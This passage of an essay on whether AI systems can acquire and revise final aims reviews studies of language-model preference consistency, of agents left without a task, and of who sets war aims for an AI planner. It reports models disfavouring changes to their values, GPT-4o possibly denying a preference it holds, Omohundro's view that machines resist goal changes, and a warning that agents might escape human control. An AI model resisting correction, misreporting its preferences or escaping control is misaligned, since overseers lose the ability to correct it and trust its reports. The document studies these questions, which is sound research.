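However, the hunger striker still gets hungry. She refuses food because she cares more about a cause, and if we keep asking why, we will eventually reach something she didn't choose, such as a sense of fairness she got from her parents. Reflection lets her weigh her aims against each other and can change which one she acts on. Since she can't choose all of them from scratch, we shouldn't require a machine to do so. The planner would need to value at least two things, be able to notice that they conflict, and be able to act differently as a result.

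Reflection also can't be necessary for having aims, since babies and dogs want things without examining what they want. It may be necessary for a kind of responsibility we expect from adults. The reply therefore succeeds against machines that can't revise their aims, but it doesn't show that no machine could revise its aims.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

A model that acquired a final aim in training should show some stable preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of things that might happen, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made the models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders and fitted the answers to

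P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is the average value a model puts on an outcome, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ turns the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have average values of 1 and 0 and each has a σ² of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. A poor fit means the choices don't follow a consistent ranking.

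The fit improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The rate was below 1% in the largest models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their most valued option more than 60% of the time.

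The developers surely didn't want some of these preferences. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. This is fairly good evidence that training can produce values nobody specified.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that it is easy to fit values to a fixed list of choices. They thought it better to test whether the preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers a shipping lane open three days a week to a new harbor crane should also prefer a lane open five days a week to the crane. They took 100 statements from the earlier study and arranged seven versions of each from least to most attractive. Models then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a given comparison if it never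 chose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one.

On average, the 16 model setups passed about 60% of the time. Yet they picked the better of two versions about 97% of the time when they compared the versions directly, so they usually knew which was better. These are the pass rates for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without extended reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
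|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |

GPT-5.4 was less consistent than its smaller Mini version, which counts against the idea that larger models always have more consistent values. Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models a great deal, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

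The test is strict because a single dip fails the model. Seven versions make six steps, so if each step had an independent chance q of not going down, the model would pass with probability q⁶. A 60% pass rate would then require q to be about 92%. The test is also lenient in one respect, since a model that responded the same way to all seven versions would pass. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little between versions.

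The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Models' preferences mostly point in a consistent direction but often contradict each other in detail. Ajayi and colleagues found the most contradictions on religion and personal freedom, and suggested that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gives some support to the earlier study. It tested models on everyday dilemmas, with and without naming the values behind each option. Larger models and models with alignment training generally changed their decisions less often.

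Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models would accept a change of values. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. The researchers note that this doesn't mean the models actively resist such changes. It is also little evidence of whether they would revise their values on reflection, because someone who dreads brainwashing may still be willing to change her mind for a good reason.

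A preference is not yet an aim, since someone can prefer that a distant shipping lane stay open and never act on it. Other researchers have therefore left models alone to see what they would pursue.

### Agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles each and could leave notes for the next cycle. Seven of the 18 runs became projects. In one, OpenAI's o3 outlined what it already knew about ant colonies, then designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones. In four other runs, the models experimented on themselves, for example by trying to predict their own next action. In the remaining seven, they wrote philosophy about their own nature.

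GPT-5 and o3 produced projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy every time. No model asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session. The prompt described each model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", so the models had some direction. Szeider thinks training on human text best explains the behavior. That doesn't rule out an acquired aim, since nobody told o3 to study ants. But ten cycles is a short time, and the experiment didn't test whether o3 would have continued its project when it had a reason to stop.

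Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with some cubes, a rock and a ring, and left each there for 30 hours. Whenever an agent stopped, a program prompted it to continue. The island reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes.

One agent laid out a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier figures to avoid repeating one. Nobody had asked for the figures, and each disappeared when the island reset. This is close to what we would expect if the agent had a final aim, because it kept returning to something that served no task.

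Another agent came close to revising an aim. It had recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", but on checking the record it found that it had caught the cubes too quickly for them to have been in the air. It canceled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The agent changed its standard of success but kept the aim of juggling, so this is a smaller revision than abandoning the shipping lane would be.

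Cloos and colleagues gave agents a file describing them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, and also ran five agents without it. The comparison is sensible but limited, because a model without the file was still trained on many stories about people on islands. The file also does not explain why agents with identical instructions took up such different pursuits. One did little except make pictures, while others climbed hills and invented sports.

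The notes matter because the models' networks did not change during the experiment. When the researchers deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's notes, the average number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two. If an agent recorded a new aim only in its notes, an operator could presumably remove that aim just as easily. A person who gives up an ambition usually doesn't need written reminders to maintain the change.

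Other agents have shown much less initiative. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models files from four public services, such as a city planning its budget, with problems for them to find. Many of the models were small, and none was among the strongest of 2026. With open prompts such as "Do what you want", the models read the files in 97% of runs, but made something or set themselves a task in only 19%. In about a third of runs, they stated that they needed an instruction. When the researchers asked for a summary of the files, the models produced something in 86% of runs.

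Some of this inactivity may be due to the choice of models. Kozachek and Srivastava later told models to look at the files and see what needed doing. Most still did little, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one of the problems in 87% of its runs. It can therefore find subgoals well once someone has told it to be useful.

Instructions can also suppress initiative. In *OpenLife* (2026), a study of long-running agents, the agents at first mostly reacted to others and seldom started anything. Their software's default prompt included the sentence "You have no independent goals", and the experimenters later removed such instructions. An agent that does nothing under that prompt may lack aims or may be following the instruction.

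*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues that agents only appear to choose their own goals, since their design and prompt always constrain them. But genes and upbringing constrain people's goals too, so constraint alone doesn't show that an agent has no aims of its own. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that present agents explore by chance and not out of curiosity. If so, an agent may take up a project without judging it worth doing.

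These experiments don't show whether the outcomes mattered to the agents. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) points out that engineers can reward an agent for exploring, but calls this a synthetic approximation of real interest in a task. It also warns that an agent with real interest might prefer useless work or escape human control.

### Who decides what the lane is for?

Scholars of war often argue that machines can't supply the aims of strategy because those aims belong to political communities. NDU Press (2025), a military affairs publisher, describes a political objective as one that would secure important national or coalition interests. It expects political leaders to set such objectives with advice from senior officers.

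*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as where the enemy has probably laid mines. Judgment determines what the possible outcomes are worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning makes judgment more valuable by making prediction cheaper, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. In their account, the highest act of judgment is "the definition of the utility function", which includes setting a war's objectives and limits.

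Suppose the planner predicts that a convoy has an 80% chance of getting through and a 20% chance of losing an escort ship with its crew. If B is the value of getting the convoy through and L is the harm of losing the escort, sending it is worthwhile when

0.8B > 0.2L

This means L must be less than four times B. Better data might change the 80% and the 20%, but someone still has to decide how many barrels of oil are worth a sailor's life. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) concludes that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

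A language model can suggest values for B and L, though, and the experiments on preferences show that its answers would be at least partly consistent. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that machines lack any understanding of why their predictions matter. This claim about ability is less convincing now that language models can explain in detail why the loss of an escort matters. Goldfarb and Lindsay also asked who makes the judgments that motivate an AI's work, which is a question about authority. Their account allows people to settle some judgments in advance and let a machine apply them.

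Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that war requires the ability to perform abduction, which means inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence. For example, a commander who sees an unguarded channel might infer that the enemy has mined it. Machine learning relies on induction, or generalizing from past cases, and they argue that more data and computing power can't turn induction into abduction.

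The experiment on the island counts against this. After an agent noticed that a throw made while jumping went unusually far, it guessed that thrown objects pick up some of the thrower's speed. It then predicted that a throw made while falling would travel less far, and it was right. The agents' explanations weren't always reliable, since one also explained the ring's long flight by aerodynamics, which the simulation didn't include. War is much harder to observe than a small island, so Hunter and Bowen could still be right that machines make poor commanders. But that would be because machines understand the situation poorly, which doesn't prevent a commander from having aims.

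Heather Roff's argument is mainly about authority. In *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014), she looks at how militaries choose targets and argues that we must understand this to see what autonomous weapons would change. In her view, drawing up a target list is inherently strategic, and giving the job to a machine undermines existing command and control.

Suppose the navy asks its planner only for a list of coastal batteries to destroy. The planner puts a battery in a crowded city at the top, because destroying it would protect the most tankers. That ranking implies a judgment about how much the people of that city count, and the attack could bring another country into the war. A machine can take over part of a political decision without having aims of its own. The planner has only chosen subgoals, but if officers approve its list without much thought, it has helped decide what kind of war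 they are fighting.

War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign affairs, gives a moral reason for people to keep making such choices: someone who surrenders a life-and-death choice gives up her status as a moral actor. It adds that a choice has several steps, so people can keep some and hand over others. An officer could let the planner estimate what each strike would achieve and still decide how many civilian deaths would be too many.

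A machine's abilities don't give it authority. A planner with excellent judgment and aims of its own would still have no right to set national policy, just as a foreign general who understands a country's interests better than its president does has no right to decide what it fights for. The planner's ability to reconsider its orders could even make a government trust it less. But armies expect officers to refuse clearly unlawful orders, so a navy might want its planner to have some of this ability.

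### What each position affirms and denies

Hunter and Bowen doubt that machines can reliably choose even the subgoals that command requires. Roff thinks they could draw up target lists, and warns against letting them. Neither argument settles whether a machine could acquire a final aim. The other positions differ as follows:

| Position | Choosing a subgoal | Acquiring a final aim nobody specified | Revising a final aim on reflection | Having a stake in success |
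|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Affirms | Allows that it may happen one day | Expects it if a machine becomes conscious | Denies that present machines feel anything |
| Jonas | Can accept the behavior | Denies that the aim would be the machine's own | Denies it for the same reason | Denies it without a living body |
| Omohundro and Russell | Affirm | Don't need it for their argument | Omohundro expects machines to resist changes to their goals | Don't need it |
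| Singh and Langosco, with their colleagues | Affirm | Affirm | Leave it open | Leave it open |
| Marks and colleagues | Can accept it | Can accept it, with human text as a source | Leave it open | Leave it open |
| Goldfarb and Lindsay | Affirm for well-defined tasks | Assign final aims to people | Assign this to people too | Don't address it |

Jonas could agree with Singh's group about everything the thirsty agent on the grid does and still disagree about whether its motive is its own. He holds that only something with a stake can have an aim, so no experiment on the agent's behavior alone could change his mind.
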